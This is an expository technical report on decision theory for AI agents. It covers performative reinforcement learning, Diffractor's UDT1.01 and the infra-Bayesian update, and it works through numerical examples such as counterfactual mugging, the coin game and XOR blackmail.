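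Mandal and colleagues study repeated retraining, in which the agent deploys a policy, observes how the environment has changed, and then finds the best policy for the changed environment. In the Surprise Game, retraining would alternate forever between never fighting and always fighting. Mandal and colleagues add a penalty on uneven action probabilities, and prove that retraining converges if the penalty is strong enough relative to how strongly the environment responds to the policy. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared action probabilities, an agent that starts by never fighting would next fight with probability 0.75, then 0.375, then about 0.56, approaching 1/2. Retraining then converges, but to a policy no better than never fighting.

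The first efficient method proven to reach the best policy came several years later, in Chen and Huang's *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agent deploys slightly different versions of its policy and compares how well they do once the environment has responded to each. In the Surprise Game, an agent at p = 1/2 could try 0.45 and 0.55, find that they are worth 0.5225 and 0.4725, and so learn to fight less. The method reaches the best policy to any desired precision in a polynomial number of trials. The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and the agent to visit every state often enough. The method also adds to V a bonus for randomising, which must be large compared with the environment's response, so it finds the policy that is best with the bonus included.

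Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, credit Bell and colleagues with first proposing this kind of environment, and divide a policy's shortfall into two parts. The first is how much better the best policy would do in the environment the current policy produces. The second is how much more the best policy earns in the environment it produces itself. At p = 1/2 in the Surprise Game, the monster is ready half the time. Against that monster, the best policy, fighting with probability 1/4, also earns 0.5, so the first part is zero. The entire shortfall of 1/16 comes from the monster's response, which an agent looking only for stability ignores.

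Basu and colleagues' method adjusts the policy using both parts, and in their experiments it earned considerably more than two methods that aim for stability. They also prove that, for one class of environments, the method comes within about 1/(1 − γ) of the best value, where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. If no single reward exceeds 1, this bound excludes very little, because the agent's total discounted reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) either.

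An environment that responds abruptly may have no stable policy. Suppose the monster is always ready if the agent's probability of fighting, p, is at least 1/2, and never ready otherwise. The agent should always fight if p is below 1/2 and never fight if p is 1/2 or more, so no value of p is stable. But the agent could pick p = 0.49 or p = 0.5 at random before each encounter, with equal chance, and the monster would respond to the value picked. The monster is then ready half the time. The agent earns 0.4975 on average, and no fixed policy would have earned more than 0.5 against the same sequence of monsters, so the mixture is almost stable. It is still a poor choice, because the agent would earn 0.745 on average by using p = 0.49 every time.

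For prediction problems where a model's forecasts influence the data it later receives, Farina and Perdomo prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) that a large class of learning algorithms leads to stable mixtures of this kind, however abruptly the data respond. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this result doesn't fully extend to agents that move through a series of states. Such an agent can always find a mixture that no small change of policy would improve, with the environment's responses held fixed. But Mandal gives an example, a chain of states that ends in either a permanent reward or none, in which some larger change would bring a definite gain whatever the mixture. A deviating agent may reach states it seldom visited before, and small changes give little information about what would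 happen there.

Another approach is to score whole policies, as UDT1.1 does. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps a list of candidate policies, including mixtures, and calculates the value of each, taking into account how the environment responds to it. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box, $10 or nothing in the closed one, and predictors of different accuracies. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking one box is worth 10a and taking both is worth 11 − 10a, so taking one is better when a is above 0.55. Averaged over 1,000 rounds at each accuracy, the agent's choices matched this threshold.

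The agent didn't have to learn anything in this test, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The same procedure would choose p = 1/4 in the Surprise Game if it were given the rules and a list of policies that included 1/4. But as with UDT1.1, the number of policies to compare grows quickly with the number of decision points.

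## Improving a policy from a guess at one's own behaviour

Comparing whole policies, as UDT1.1 requires, quickly becomes infeasible as the number of steps grows. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step and then makes one of two observations. In a five-step problem, it has made between zero and four observations when it acts, so it has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decision points and 2³¹ deterministic policies, or about two billion. With ten steps, it has 1,023 decision points and about 10³⁰⁸ policies. A computer that checked a billion policies a second would finish the five-step search in about two seconds, but the ten-step search would take about 10²⁹⁹ seconds.

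No shortcut works for every problem. For any policy, there could be a predictor that rewards the agent for following exactly that policy and punishes it for anything else. An agent that knows only that some such predictor exists can only guess which policy to follow. Diffractor thinks that earlier attempts to turn UDT into a practical algorithm stalled because they allowed for every conceivable predictor. Similarly, no machine learning method can learn every conceivable pattern from a modest amount of data. Useful methods work because the patterns people care about are simpler than most conceivable ones.

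UDT1.01 is Diffractor's attempt at an algorithm for a narrower class of problems. Like UDT1.0, it chooses one action at a time. But it starts from a baseline policy, the agent's best guess at its own behaviour in every situation, and searches for a small change at the current decision point that would raise V.

### From a baseline to a slope

With two decision points and V = a + bx + cy + dxy, let the baseline probabilities be x₀ and y₀, and let V₀ be the baseline's value. Close to the baseline,

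V ≈ V₀ + (b + dy₀)(x − x₀) + (c + dx₀)(y − y₀).

The right-hand side is affine, so each action now has a definite effect. That effect still depends on the agent's behaviour elsewhere, but only through the baseline. The slope for x contains y₀, the agent's guess about what it does at the other decision point.

The approximation leaves out d(x − x₀)(y − y₀), the extra effect of changing both choices together. This term is negligible for small changes but can be very large for big ones. In the coin game with the $10 and $20 prizes, suppose the baseline is to choose $20 with probability 0.2 on each side. V₀ is then $7.20 and both slopes are −4, so the approximate value of "always $20" is $0.80. Its true value is $20, and the missing term accounts for the $19.20 difference.

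Diffractor uses the same device on the probabilities of observations. In a locally affine environment, the probability of each next observation is an affine function of the policy, whatever the agent has observed so far. Any problem whose probabilities vary smoothly with the policy becomes locally affine if the agent replaces each probability with its affine approximation at the baseline. The results can fall below 0 or above 1, however. Suppose Omega pays out with probability x², where x is the agent's probability of paying. At a baseline of x = 0.8, the affine approximation is 1.6x − 0.64, which gives a "probability" of −0.64 for an agent that never pays. Diffractor calls an environment strongly locally affine if its probabilities always stay between 0 and 1.

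The saving from affineness grows quickly with the number of steps. The last three rows of the table use Diffractor's rough formulas.

| | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | 31 | 1,023 |
| Deterministic policies | 2 billion | 10³⁰⁸ |
| Numbers needed for an unrestricted problem | 275 billion | 4 × 10³¹¹ |
| Numbers needed for a locally affine problem | 4,096 | 4.2 million |
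| Numbers needed for effects on expected utility alone | 64 | 2,048 |

An unrestricted problem requires separate entries for every policy, while a locally affine one requires only the effect of each decision point on each of the others. The last row records only how each action affects the agent's present expected utility, not how that effect comes about. People often reason this way. For example, someone may know that being a person who keeps secrets is generally beneficial without being able to list the times it has helped.

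### Influence and early commitments

One decision point's influence on another is how much switching the agent's action at the first changes the probability of what the agent observes next at the second. If the stranded hitchhiker's driver is right 99 per cent of the time, paying in town instead of refusing raises the probability of getting the ride from 1 to 99 per cent, an influence of 0.98. An event's influence measure lists the size of every decision point's influence on that event.

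Diffractor compares a decision point's influence on early events with the probability of reaching it. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and the agent reaches some decision point with probability 0.001. Its choice there can change V by at most about 0.001 through what happens afterwards. If the same choice has an influence of 0.03 on the very first observation, it can change V by up to 0.03 that way, so the agent will probably choose based on the early effect. If the influence is only 0.00001, the agent can focus on making the present situation go well.

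This comparison is a rough guide because it ignores the stakes. A hitchhiker who would pay reaches town with probability 0.99, almost the same as the influence of 0.98. The decision turns out as it does because paying costs 0.1 and being rescued is worth 0.4 more than dying. A full calculation would also add up the choice's influence on every other event, weighted by the probability of reaching the point where that event happens.

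A common worry about UDT is that an agent may keep obeying commitments it made when it knew almost nothing. Influence measures make this worry precise. Consider, at each step, the ratio of the present decision point's influence on some early event to the probability of reaching that decision point. If the average of this ratio tends to zero over time, the agent defers to its early self on a vanishing share of occasions. For example, if the two observations are equally likely at every step, the agent reaches a given decision point after n steps with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If influence on the start shrinks as 4⁻ⁿ, the ratio is 2⁻ⁿ and the agent outgrows its early commitments. If influence shrinks only as 2⁻ⁿ, the ratio stays at 1 and the agent continues to defer to its early self.

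Strongly locally affine environments limit the problem, because the agent defers to its earliest self less than once on average. Suppose that at every decision point the agent takes whichever action makes a given first observation more likely. Switching all of these actions would lower the observation's probability by the sum of the decision points' influences, so that sum is at most 1. The agent defers at the decision points whose influence on the first observation exceeds their own probability. The number of these it expects to visit is the sum of their probabilities, which is less than the sum of their influences and so less than 1.

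This limit does not hold for the predictor who rewards only one exact policy. In the ten-step problem, if the agent's baseline is that policy, a single deviation anywhere loses the entire reward. All 1,023 decision points therefore have an influence of 1, and the agent must still follow the policy exactly to get the reward, however much experience it has.

The limit has two weaknesses. It is an average weighted by the prior, so the agent might still defer to its early self forever in a course of events it thought very unlikely. It also doesn't apply to every problem that an agent has made affine by taking slopes, because the approximate probabilities can fall below 0 or rise above 1. This happens in the exact-policy predictor problem, so an agent that uses slopes still needs some other protection there.

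### Many small steps or one leap

In the Surprise Game, the slope of V is 0.5 − 2p, where p is the probability of fighting. An agent that starts with a guess of p = 0 and repeatedly adds a tenth of the slope moves to 0.05, then 0.09, then 0.122. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the best value, 1/4, so p is about 0.22 after ten steps. If the agent adds the whole slope each time instead, it alternates between 0 and 0.5 forever.

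Diffractor also proposes a cruder rule. The agent calculates the slope once and takes the action that the slope favours. It fights for certain if it thinks its probability of fighting is below 1/4, and plays safe for certain if it thinks the probability is above 1/4.

This rule works badly with a fixed baseline. An agent convinced it never fights will fight every time and get nothing. The rule works only if the agent's beliefs about itself track its behaviour. Suppose it estimates p as the share of past encounters in which it fought, and plays safe when the estimate is exactly 1/4. It fights in the first encounter, the sixth, the tenth, the fourteenth and every fourth one after that, so its long-run rate is 1/4 without any randomising. If the monster responds to that rate, the agent averages 9/16, the best possible value.

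But a monster that noticed the pattern would be ready for every fight, and the agent would average 0.375, less than it gets by always playing safe. The agent's next action therefore has to be as unpredictable to the monster as a coin toss. Diffractor suggests that the agent form its beliefs with a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has worked out whether they are true. It works like a betting market where simple programs trade on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. A program that detects a pattern in the agent's behaviour can profit from it, and its trades move the price until the pattern disappears. The price of "the agent will fight" should then hover around 1/4, dipping below it about a quarter of the time, at moments none of the traders can predict. A monster with much more computing power than the traders could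 still predict those moments.

### A baseline that confirms itself

In the coin game, the slope for choosing $20 is −10 + 30y on heads and −10 + 30x on tails, where x and y are the baseline probabilities of choosing $20 on heads and tails respectively. An agent with a baseline of 0.3 on both sides finds slopes of −1 and chooses $10. Its next guess about itself will be nearer to 0, and the slopes will be nearer to −10. Its original guess was inaccurate, but acting on it has made $10 the right choice for an agent that changes one action at a time.

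| Baseline on heads, tails | Slope on heads, tails | Payoff from the one-step rule | Where small steps lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3 | −1, −1 | $10 | always $10 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 2, 2 | $20 | always $20 |
| 0.1, 0.5 | 5, −7 | nothing | always $10 |
| 0.1, 0.6 | 8, −7 | nothing | always $20 |

When the two baselines lie on opposite sides of 1/3, the agent's two selves fail to coordinate. The self that sees heads chooses $20 because it thinks the other probably will, and the self that sees tails chooses $10 for the same reason. If each then treats the other's latest action as the new baseline, they swap choices every time and never coordinate.

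Small steps avoid this cycle. They shrink the difference between x and y and move x + y further from 2/3. An agent ends at "always $20" if the two baseline probabilities add up to more than 2/3, and at "always $10" if they add up to less. If all pairs of baseline probabilities are equally likely, the agent ends at "always $10", the worse policy, with probability 2/9.

### Whether large policy spaces have few traps

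Diffractor accepts that an agent which improves its policy in small steps may miss the best policy, but expects it to find a good one because policy spaces have so many dimensions. Neural networks are an encouraging precedent, since gradient methods train them well without any guarantee of finding the best settings. Intuitively, the agent gets stuck only at a policy that no single change improves, and each extra decision point adds another change that might improve it.

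For example, suppose each of the two billion policies in the five-step problem has a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A policy has a 1/32 chance of beating all 31 of its neighbours, which differ from it at one decision point, so the problem has about 67 million local optima. But a policy that beats 31 random neighbours is usually good, and the average value of a local optimum is 32/33, or about 0.97. The agent will almost certainly miss the best policy but lose very little.

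The tests by Tewolde and colleagues on forgetful agents are also fairly encouraging. They ran each local method from 12 random starting policies and reported the median. In the main results, the commercial solver Gurobi finished on six problems, and every local method matched the best value on all six. On one large problem about testing an agent in simulation, the local methods reached 8.54, while Gurobi had reached only 6.41 when it ran out of time. Randomly generated problems were harder. On one with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 without finishing, while the local methods reached 0.55 to 0.65.

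Problems that require coordination are different. A Nash equilibrium is strict if any player who changes strategy alone does worse. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* proves in its second theorem that, when all players share one payoff, every strict equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient methods. "Always $10" is a strict equilibrium in the coin game, and it remains one however many unrelated decisions the agent also has to make.

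Adding decisions can make the trap worse. In a version of the coin game with ten situations, the agent gets $20 if it would choose $20 in all ten, $10 if it would choose $10 in all ten, and nothing otherwise. If the baseline probability of choosing $20 is the same in every situation, it must be at least 0.48 for the agent to move towards $20, compared with 1/3 in the original game. An agent that always chooses $10 would have to change all ten choices at once to get $20.

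If the agent instead plays ten separate coin games, it has 1,024 deterministic local optima, one for each combination of good and bad outcomes. A random baseline leads to the best combination only 8 per cent of the time. But the agent still averages about $178 out of a possible $200, because getting stuck in one game does no harm in the others. The harm from getting stuck depends on how tightly the payoffs link the decisions.

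A local optimum can also be worse than the best policy by any amount. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a two-player example in which both players get K if both act, nothing if neither does, and a penalty P if only one does. "Neither acts" is a strict equilibrium for any positive P, so the loss from staying there grows without limit as K grows. To escape, the players need a baseline probability of acting above P/(K + 2P). With K = 100, this threshold is about 1 per cent when P = 1 and about 48 per cent when P = 1,000. In this game, therefore, a large K makes the equilibrium much worse than the best policy but also easy to escape, unless P is large too.

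Tewolde and colleagues construct a problem that is both costly and hard to avoid. It has a single decision point that can recur many times, and one instance has the value

V = 100(x¹⁰⁰ − 0.01)².

Always taking the action is worth 98 and never taking it is worth 0.01. But V falls as x rises from 0 to about 0.955, so a local method with a random starting point has a 95 per cent chance of moving towards never taking the action.

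They also show that large steps can help or hurt. This matters for the one-step rule because, like regret matching, it often jumps straight to the favoured action. If V is proportional to (x − 1/4)²(x − 3/4)², small steps from near the middle lead to x = 1/2, but a jump to either end gives nine times the value. If V is 16x²(1 − x)², small steps lead to the best policy, x = 1/2, but a jump to either end gives a value of zero. The slope is also zero at the ends, so the agent stays there.

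Suppose the players in a game are interchangeable, share one payoff and follow a common strategy. Emmons and colleagues prove that if this strategy is a local optimum, meaning that no small change to it improves the payoff, then no player can gain by changing alone, however large the change. A local optimum therefore rules out mistakes that one of the agent's selves could correct alone, but it doesn't rule out the coin game's trap, which takes two selves to escape.

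Selves that act separately can escape a poor policy such as "always $10" if they have many practice rounds and experiment more when payoffs are low. Under one such rule for the coin game, a randomly chosen self redraws its choice by a fair coin with probability e^(−V/2), where V is the last payoff in dollars. The other self repeats its last choice, as does the chosen self if it doesn't redraw. The chosen self always redraws after a mismatch, about once in 150 rounds after a $10 payoff, and about once in 22,000 after a $20 payoff. In the long run, the pair spends over 99 per cent of its time at "always $20". However, it takes about 600 rounds on average to get there from "always $10", and an agent that faces the game once has to imagine those rounds.

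So the number of dimensions alone is weak grounds for confidence. The claim is plausible for problems in which most choices interact loosely, but much less plausible when a predictor pays only for particular combinations of choices, as in the problems that made UDT1.1 necessary.

### Where the baseline comes from

A baseline policy is a belief about what the agent does in situations it has mostly not thought about. Diffractor distinguishes two kinds of information that can affect a choice. A plannable observation is one the agent could prepare a response to in advance, such as "the coin landed tails". An unplanned observation is something the agent learns while working out what to do, such as its estimate of how much its behaviour in wartime affects the chance of war. That estimate changes the agent's action but is not in the policy's list of situations and responses.

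Adding such estimates to the list would make it far longer, and choosing good responses would require further calculations, whose results would be new observations the agent hadn't planned for. An agent can't plan for everything it will learn while planning. UDT1.1 hides this difficulty by assuming that the agent has all the relevant facts about its environment before it starts.

Thinking for longer usually helps an agent, but in some problems the agent does worse if it uses what it has worked out. If it has to guess whether a distant digit of π is even, it has a 1/2 chance of being right before it calculates the digit and can be certain afterwards. But suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π in place of a coin. Omega asks for $10 if the digit is even, and pays $100 if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid on even. An agent that calculates the digit and finds it even will see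 no reason to pay, although an agent that didn't yet know the digit would have wanted to be one that pays.

abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a compromise. The author is Abram Demski, who later co-wrote *Understanding Trust*. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses those early beliefs to choose a policy. The policy then tells it how to use the beliefs of an inductor that has run for much longer. If the digit is too hard for the short run, the agent commits to paying before it knows the answer, and does pay.

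It is hard to decide how long the short run should be. If it is too long, the agent already knows the digit when it chooses its policy. If it is too short, the agent's early beliefs are too chaotic for it to choose a sensible policy. abramdemski calls the method a dirty trick for this reason and offers no principled way to set the time. In a comment, Richard Ngo suggested adding an intermediate stage. Martín Soto replied that more stages give more protection against learning too much but do not remove the basic trade-off, because the agent would already have to know which information it was better off ignoring.

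In *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, Diffractor proposes letting the early self think about each question for a time proportional to the question's length. A trillion has 13 digits and a quadrillion has 16, so the early self gets only slightly longer to think about the more distant digit, and far too little time to calculate either. The agent therefore pays. If Omega instead bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the early self can see the answer as soon as it reads the number, so the agent doesn't pay.

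A commenter objected that what matters is whether the agent believes that Omega didn't work out the digit first and would really have paid, rather than the amount of calculation. This is a fair concern, since an Omega that chose only even digits would collect money without ever having to pay. But even if Omega is honest, the agent still has to decide which of its own beliefs to act on.

### Which past self to consult

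UDT1.01 uses different beliefs for different effects of the same action. Its value for an action is a sum of four kinds of terms:

- Causal effects are ordinary consequences, which the agent judges by its present beliefs.
- Retrocausal effects are effects on what happened earlier, because somebody predicted the action. For these the agent uses the beliefs of the past self who was still waiting to see what would happen, such as the hitchhiker in the desert.
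- Acausal effects are effects on other branches. Here the agent uses the beliefs of its latest self who didn't yet know which branch it would be in.
- A correction covers cases in which an earlier self expected its later self to misjudge an action, because committing early has a value that deciding later lacks.

In each case, Diffractor looks for the most recent self who could still have committed the agent to an action and hadn't yet seen the action's effect. An earlier self would have preferred to wait and learn more, while a later one would already know the outcome and see nothing left to influence. Selves in other branches could never have committed this one, and the agent doesn't yet have access to its future beliefs.

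Past commitments count as reasons that present facts can outweigh. In the small counterfactual mugging, the agent's earlier self values paying at 0.5 × $100 = $50 because of its effect on the heads branch. The cost is half of whatever the $10 is worth to the agent now. Suppose the agent learns after the toss that it needs its last $10 for a taxi to a job interview worth $300. By its present beliefs, paying now costs 0.5 × $300 = $150, which is more than $50, so it refuses.

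The correction term applies, for example, when an opponent can see a commitment the agent makes today but can't predict what the agent will decide tomorrow. Normally, an agent expects its later, better-informed choice to be at least as good as any choice it could make now. This expectation depends on the assumption that postponing an action doesn't make it less valuable. With such an opponent, postponing does make it less valuable, because the agent loses the chance to influence the opponent.

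Diffractor arrived at these terms by applying the one-step rule to whole decision methods instead of single actions. This showed that, in a plannable situation, mixing a little of UDT1.01 into the agent's current method helps at least as much as mixing in a little of any other method. This result covers only small changes, so an agent that follows UDT1.01 can remain stuck at "always $10" in the coin game.

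### Five posts out of ten

The result also rests on assumptions that Diffractor calls worryingly strong. The start of the series assumes that there is a fact about how each choice affects every other, and that all the agent's selves agree on it. Once they have to learn these effects by thinking, selves with different observations can disagree and work against each other. The agent's early beliefs must also be good enough to rely on, and Diffractor could not get a logical inductor to supply such beliefs.

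An ordinary logical inductor is poorly suited to the task. A late self needs to ask an early one about any of an exponential number of situations, but by a given day the inductor has priced far fewer statements. Each price can also depend on every other, so no price can be computed in isolation. The fifth post describes a fix that places statements on the floors of an infinite hotel, with longer statements higher up. A trader on any floor may look only at prices on that floor or below, from that day or earlier, and carries its remaining money upstairs. The agent can then find the price of one statement by solving a finite number of finite problems.

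The same post lists three difficulties with the repair:

- Traders can no longer use the prices of long statements to correct the prices of short ones. Diffractor's own argument that an agent would want to adopt UDT1.01 depends on a bet of that kind.
- A trader can push a price to an extreme for a fraction of a cent. The market may therefore report large influences in a great many situations, which could leave the agent bound by bad early commitments. Making traders bid for influence in auctions might prevent this, but Diffractor had not worked out how.
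- Beliefs about very distant situations will be poor whatever the design, because a trader who corrects them has to wait a very long time to get its money back.

Diffractor began the series in March 2024. The Alignment Forum's index listed five of the ten planned posts in December 2025, and no sixth has turned up since. According to the series page on LessWrong, an algorithm was still planned for the eighth post in November 2026. The description of the four terms is therefore an outline of UDT1.01, without the full equation or the proof. Diffractor had encouraged others to take up the problem of early beliefs, saying they would probably get further.

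Demski and colleagues published their study of self-trusting agents a year after the series began. Earlier researchers had studied agents that act only on what they can prove, and ran into Löb's theorem, which limits how far such an agent can trust its own proofs. Demski and colleagues avoid this obstacle by using expected utility, but leave open how an agent could calculate a good baseline.

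## Planning for the worst case: the infra-Bayesian update

An agent that follows UDT1.01 has to estimate how its action affects branches it is not in. Diffractor (Alex Appel) simplified this task with an idea from infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian agent updates on what it observes, but it also keeps a record of how well it would have done if it had observed something else. This record removes its incentive to abandon a plan that was best according to the prior.

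### Beliefs as sets of environments

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each environment it can describe. The usual proofs that such an agent learns to act well assume that the true environment is one of these. This assumption is unrealistic when the environment contains the agent itself and other things at least as complicated. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) proposed infra-Bayesianism for agents in such environments in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

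An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes part of the environment and leaves the rest open. "The ferry runs on even-numbered days", for example, leaves open what happens on odd-numbered days. The hypothesis is therefore a set of environments, one for each way of filling in the rest, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. It scores a policy by its expected utility in whichever member is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest score. For a set of environments e,

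V(π) = min over e of E[U | π, e].

The agent can also assign probabilities to several hypotheses and average their worst cases. If one of its hypotheses is true and its hypotheses are learnable, the agent is guaranteed to do at least about as well in the long run as the best worst case available to someone who knew from the start that the hypothesis was true. It will often do better, because the real environment need not be the worst one in the set.

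The scoring rule is older than infra-Bayesianism. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for it in 1989. Economists call the rule maxmin expected utility, and they call uncertainty without probabilities "ambiguity" or "Knightian uncertainty".

### Two bets

The following example is this report's, not Kosoy and Appel's. An agent observes L or R, each with probability 1/2. After either observation, it can take a safe payoff of 0.4 or bet. The agent's set contains two environments. In environment 1, the bet pays 1 at L and 0 at R. In environment 2, it pays 0 at L and 1 at R.

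| At L | At R | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet | bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bet | safe | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| safe | bet | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| safe | safe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Betting after both observations guarantees 0.5, because exactly one of the two bets pays in each environment. A single bet guarantees only 0.2, so each bet is worth making only if the agent would also make the other.

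This problem has no predictor. If x is the probability of betting at L and y the probability of betting at R, the policy is worth 0.4 + 0.3x − 0.2y in environment 1 and 0.4 − 0.2x + 0.3y in environment 2. Neither formula has a cross term, so an agent that knew which environment it was in could settle each choice separately. A Bayesian agent that gave environment 1 a probability of q could too, because it would bet at L if q was above 0.4 and at R if q was below 0.6, regardless of what it would do after the other observation.

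The entanglement comes from taking the minimum, which gives

V = 0.4 + 0.3 × min(x, y) − 0.2 × max(x, y).

The gain from raising x is 0.3 while x is below y and −0.2 when x is above y, so the best x equals y. The same is true with x and y swapped, which makes the dependence mutual. If the agent bets more often at L than at R, environment 2 is the worst case, and extra bets at L make it worse. If it bets more often at R, environment 1 is the worst case, and extra bets at L help. The agent's behaviour at R therefore determines which environment it must guard against at L. Kosoy and Appel describe the minimum as the choice of an imaginary opponent called Murphy, who picks the environment after seeing the whole policy. Murphy resembles a predictor in this respect, although neither environment contains one.

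Every policy with x = y is a local optimum, including "always safe", because changing either probability alone lowers V. V is also concave in the day-and-night version of the Surprise Game, but the agent can't get stuck there because V is smooth. Here V has a crease along the line x = y. "Always safe" is still easier to leave than "always $10" in the coin game. If the agent raises both probabilities by the same small amount t, it gains 0.1t, so it can leave in arbitrarily small steps, provided it takes them at both decision points together.

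### What the agent carries forward

Suppose the agent has observed L. For each environment in its set, the infra-Bayesian update produces a triple (λ, e, b):

- λ is the probability, in that environment, of reaching the present decision point.
- e describes what happens from here on.
- b is the part of the policy's expected utility that comes from not reaching this point, which is the probability of not reaching it multiplied by the expected utility in that case.

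The agent then scores an action by multiplying the action's value in e by λ and adding b for each triple, then taking the lowest total. In the two-bet example, λ is 0.5 in both environments, and b is half of what the agent would have earned at R.

If the agent would bet at R, b is 0 in environment 1 and 0.5 in environment 2. Betting at L gives 0.5 + 0 in environment 1 and 0 + 0.5 in environment 2, so its score is 0.5. Playing safe gives 0.2 + 0 and 0.2 + 0.5, so its score is 0.2, and the agent bets at L.

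If the agent would play safe at R, b is 0.2 in both environments. Betting at L then gives 0.7 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, for a score of 0.2, while playing safe gives 0.4 in both, so the agent plays safe. All four scores equal the worst cases the agent calculated before observing anything.

Suppose the agent drops b and considers only what can still happen. Betting at L is worth 0.5 in environment 1 and nothing in environment 2, so its worst-case score is 0, while playing safe scores 0.2. The agent therefore plays safe at L, whatever it would have done at R. It plays safe at R for the same reason. Playing safe at both points scores 0.4, but before the observation the agent would have planned to bet at both, which scores 0.5. It abandons that plan after either observation, so it is dynamically inconsistent.

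Only the differences in b between environments affect the decision. If the agent would play safe at R, b is the same in both environments, so dropping it changes every total by the same amount and leaves the highest-scoring action the same. Dropping b matters when the agent would bet at R, because a bet at R pays off in exactly the environment where the bet at L fails.

The update does not determine whether the agent always bets or always plays safe. If the agent at either L or R correctly believes it would play safe at the other point, it plays safe too. Both selves have updated properly, and each agrees with the earlier self about what is best given the rest of the policy. To move from "always safe" (0.4) to "always bet" (0.5), the agent still has to compare whole policies or change both choices together.

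### The general rule

The full theory treats λ and e as one object, a measure λμ, where μ is a probability distribution over complete histories. The pair (λμ, b) is an affine measure. It assigns a utility function U the value λE[U] + b, with the expectation taken under μ, and the agent scores a policy by the lowest such value in its set. Aryal and colleagues give the update in this form. When the agent observes an event h,

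- λμ becomes λμ restricted to histories in which h happens, and
- b becomes b plus λ times the expected utility from histories in which h does not happen.

A second step rescales all the results so that a utility of 0 everywhere scores 0 and a utility of 1 everywhere scores 1. Let c be the score, by the prior, of a policy if everything after h were worth 0, and let c + P be its score if everything after h were worth 1. The rescaling subtracts c and divides by P. It follows that

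prior score of the policy = c + P × updated score of its continuation after h.

In the two-bet example, if the agent would bet at R, c is 0 and P is 0.5. After rescaling, betting at L scores 1 and playing safe there scores 0.4, and the formula recovers the prior scores of 0.5 and 0.2. If the agent would play safe at R, c is 0.2 and P is still 0.5. Betting at L then scores 0 and playing safe there scores 0.4, and the prior scores are 0.2 and 0.4.

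The consistency theorem follows from this formula. If two policies differ only in how they continue after h, then c and P are the same for both. Since P is positive whenever the update is defined, the updated agent ranks the two continuations in the same order as the original agent ranks the two policies, ties included. Kosoy and Appel prove this for any hypothesis that meets their general conditions, including hypotheses about environments that respond to the agent's policy.

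P replaces the probability of h in Bayes' rule, but it is not a true probability. Suppose environment 1 gives L a probability of 0.6, environment 2 gives it 0.4, and the agent plans to bet after both observations. Then P is 0.6 for L and 0.6 for R, which add up to 1.2. When the set contains only one environment, b cancels and P is the ordinary probability, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

To calculate λ and b, the agent has to know its policy in the histories that h has ruled out, but not what it will do after h, which it is now deciding. In the two-bet example, an agent at L needs to know only its choice at R. It doesn't need the details of the other branches, because b compresses them into one number for each environment. Diffractor later borrowed this idea for UDT1.01.

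### Turning predictors into environments

The environments described so far respond to the agent's actions but not to its policy. To represent a predictor, Kosoy and Appel give the agent a separate environment for each prediction the predictor might have made. In each environment, the predictor acts on its prediction, whatever the agent's real policy is. If the agent ever contradicts the prediction, the history ends and the agent receives an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. This fictitious reward prevents an environment with a false prediction from being the worst case, because an agent with any chance of reaching Nirvana has infinite expected utility.

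In the small counterfactual mugging, with its $10 payment on tails and $100 prize on heads, Omega can make two predictions.

| Agent's policy | Omega predicts "pay" | Omega predicts "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 45 | Nirvana | 45 |
| refuse | Nirvana | 0 | 0 |

The worst case for each policy is now the environment in which Omega predicts it correctly, so the agent pays. It also pays after seeing tails, when λ is 0.5 in both environments and b is 50 where Omega predicts payment and 0 where it predicts refusal. Paying then scores 50 − 5 = 45, and refusing scores 0.

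Brittany Gelb's 2025 sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses a variant without infinite rewards. Its fifth part, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, treats an action that contradicts the prediction as a logical contradiction and drops the probability of that history from the calculation. The agent minimises its worst-case loss. The dropped probability adds no loss, so an environment with a false prediction again tends not to be the worst.

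One of Gelb's examples is XOR blackmail. A house has a 1 per cent chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter only if there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. An owner who would pay gets the letter 99 per cent of the time and loses $10,990 on average, including termite damage. An owner who would refuse gets the letter only when there are termites, and loses $10,000 on average.

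The encoding gives the same figures. For an owner who refuses, the false prediction "will pay" means that the letter arrives whenever there are no termites. Refusing then contradicts the prediction, so those histories drop out, leaving the 1 per cent chance of termites and an expected loss of $10,000. For an owner who pays, the false prediction "will refuse" produces no loss, so the worst case is the correct prediction, with an expected loss of $10,990. The agent therefore refuses, as an updateless agent would.

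### Predictions the agent cannot disprove

The method fails when a false prediction keeps the agent out of the only situation where it could prove the prediction false. In the problem with two transparent boxes, the first box holds $1,000, and a perfect predictor puts $1 million in the second only if it foresees that the agent would take just the second box on seeing it full. Suppose the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes if it saw that box full. The second box is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and nothing it does contradicts the prediction.

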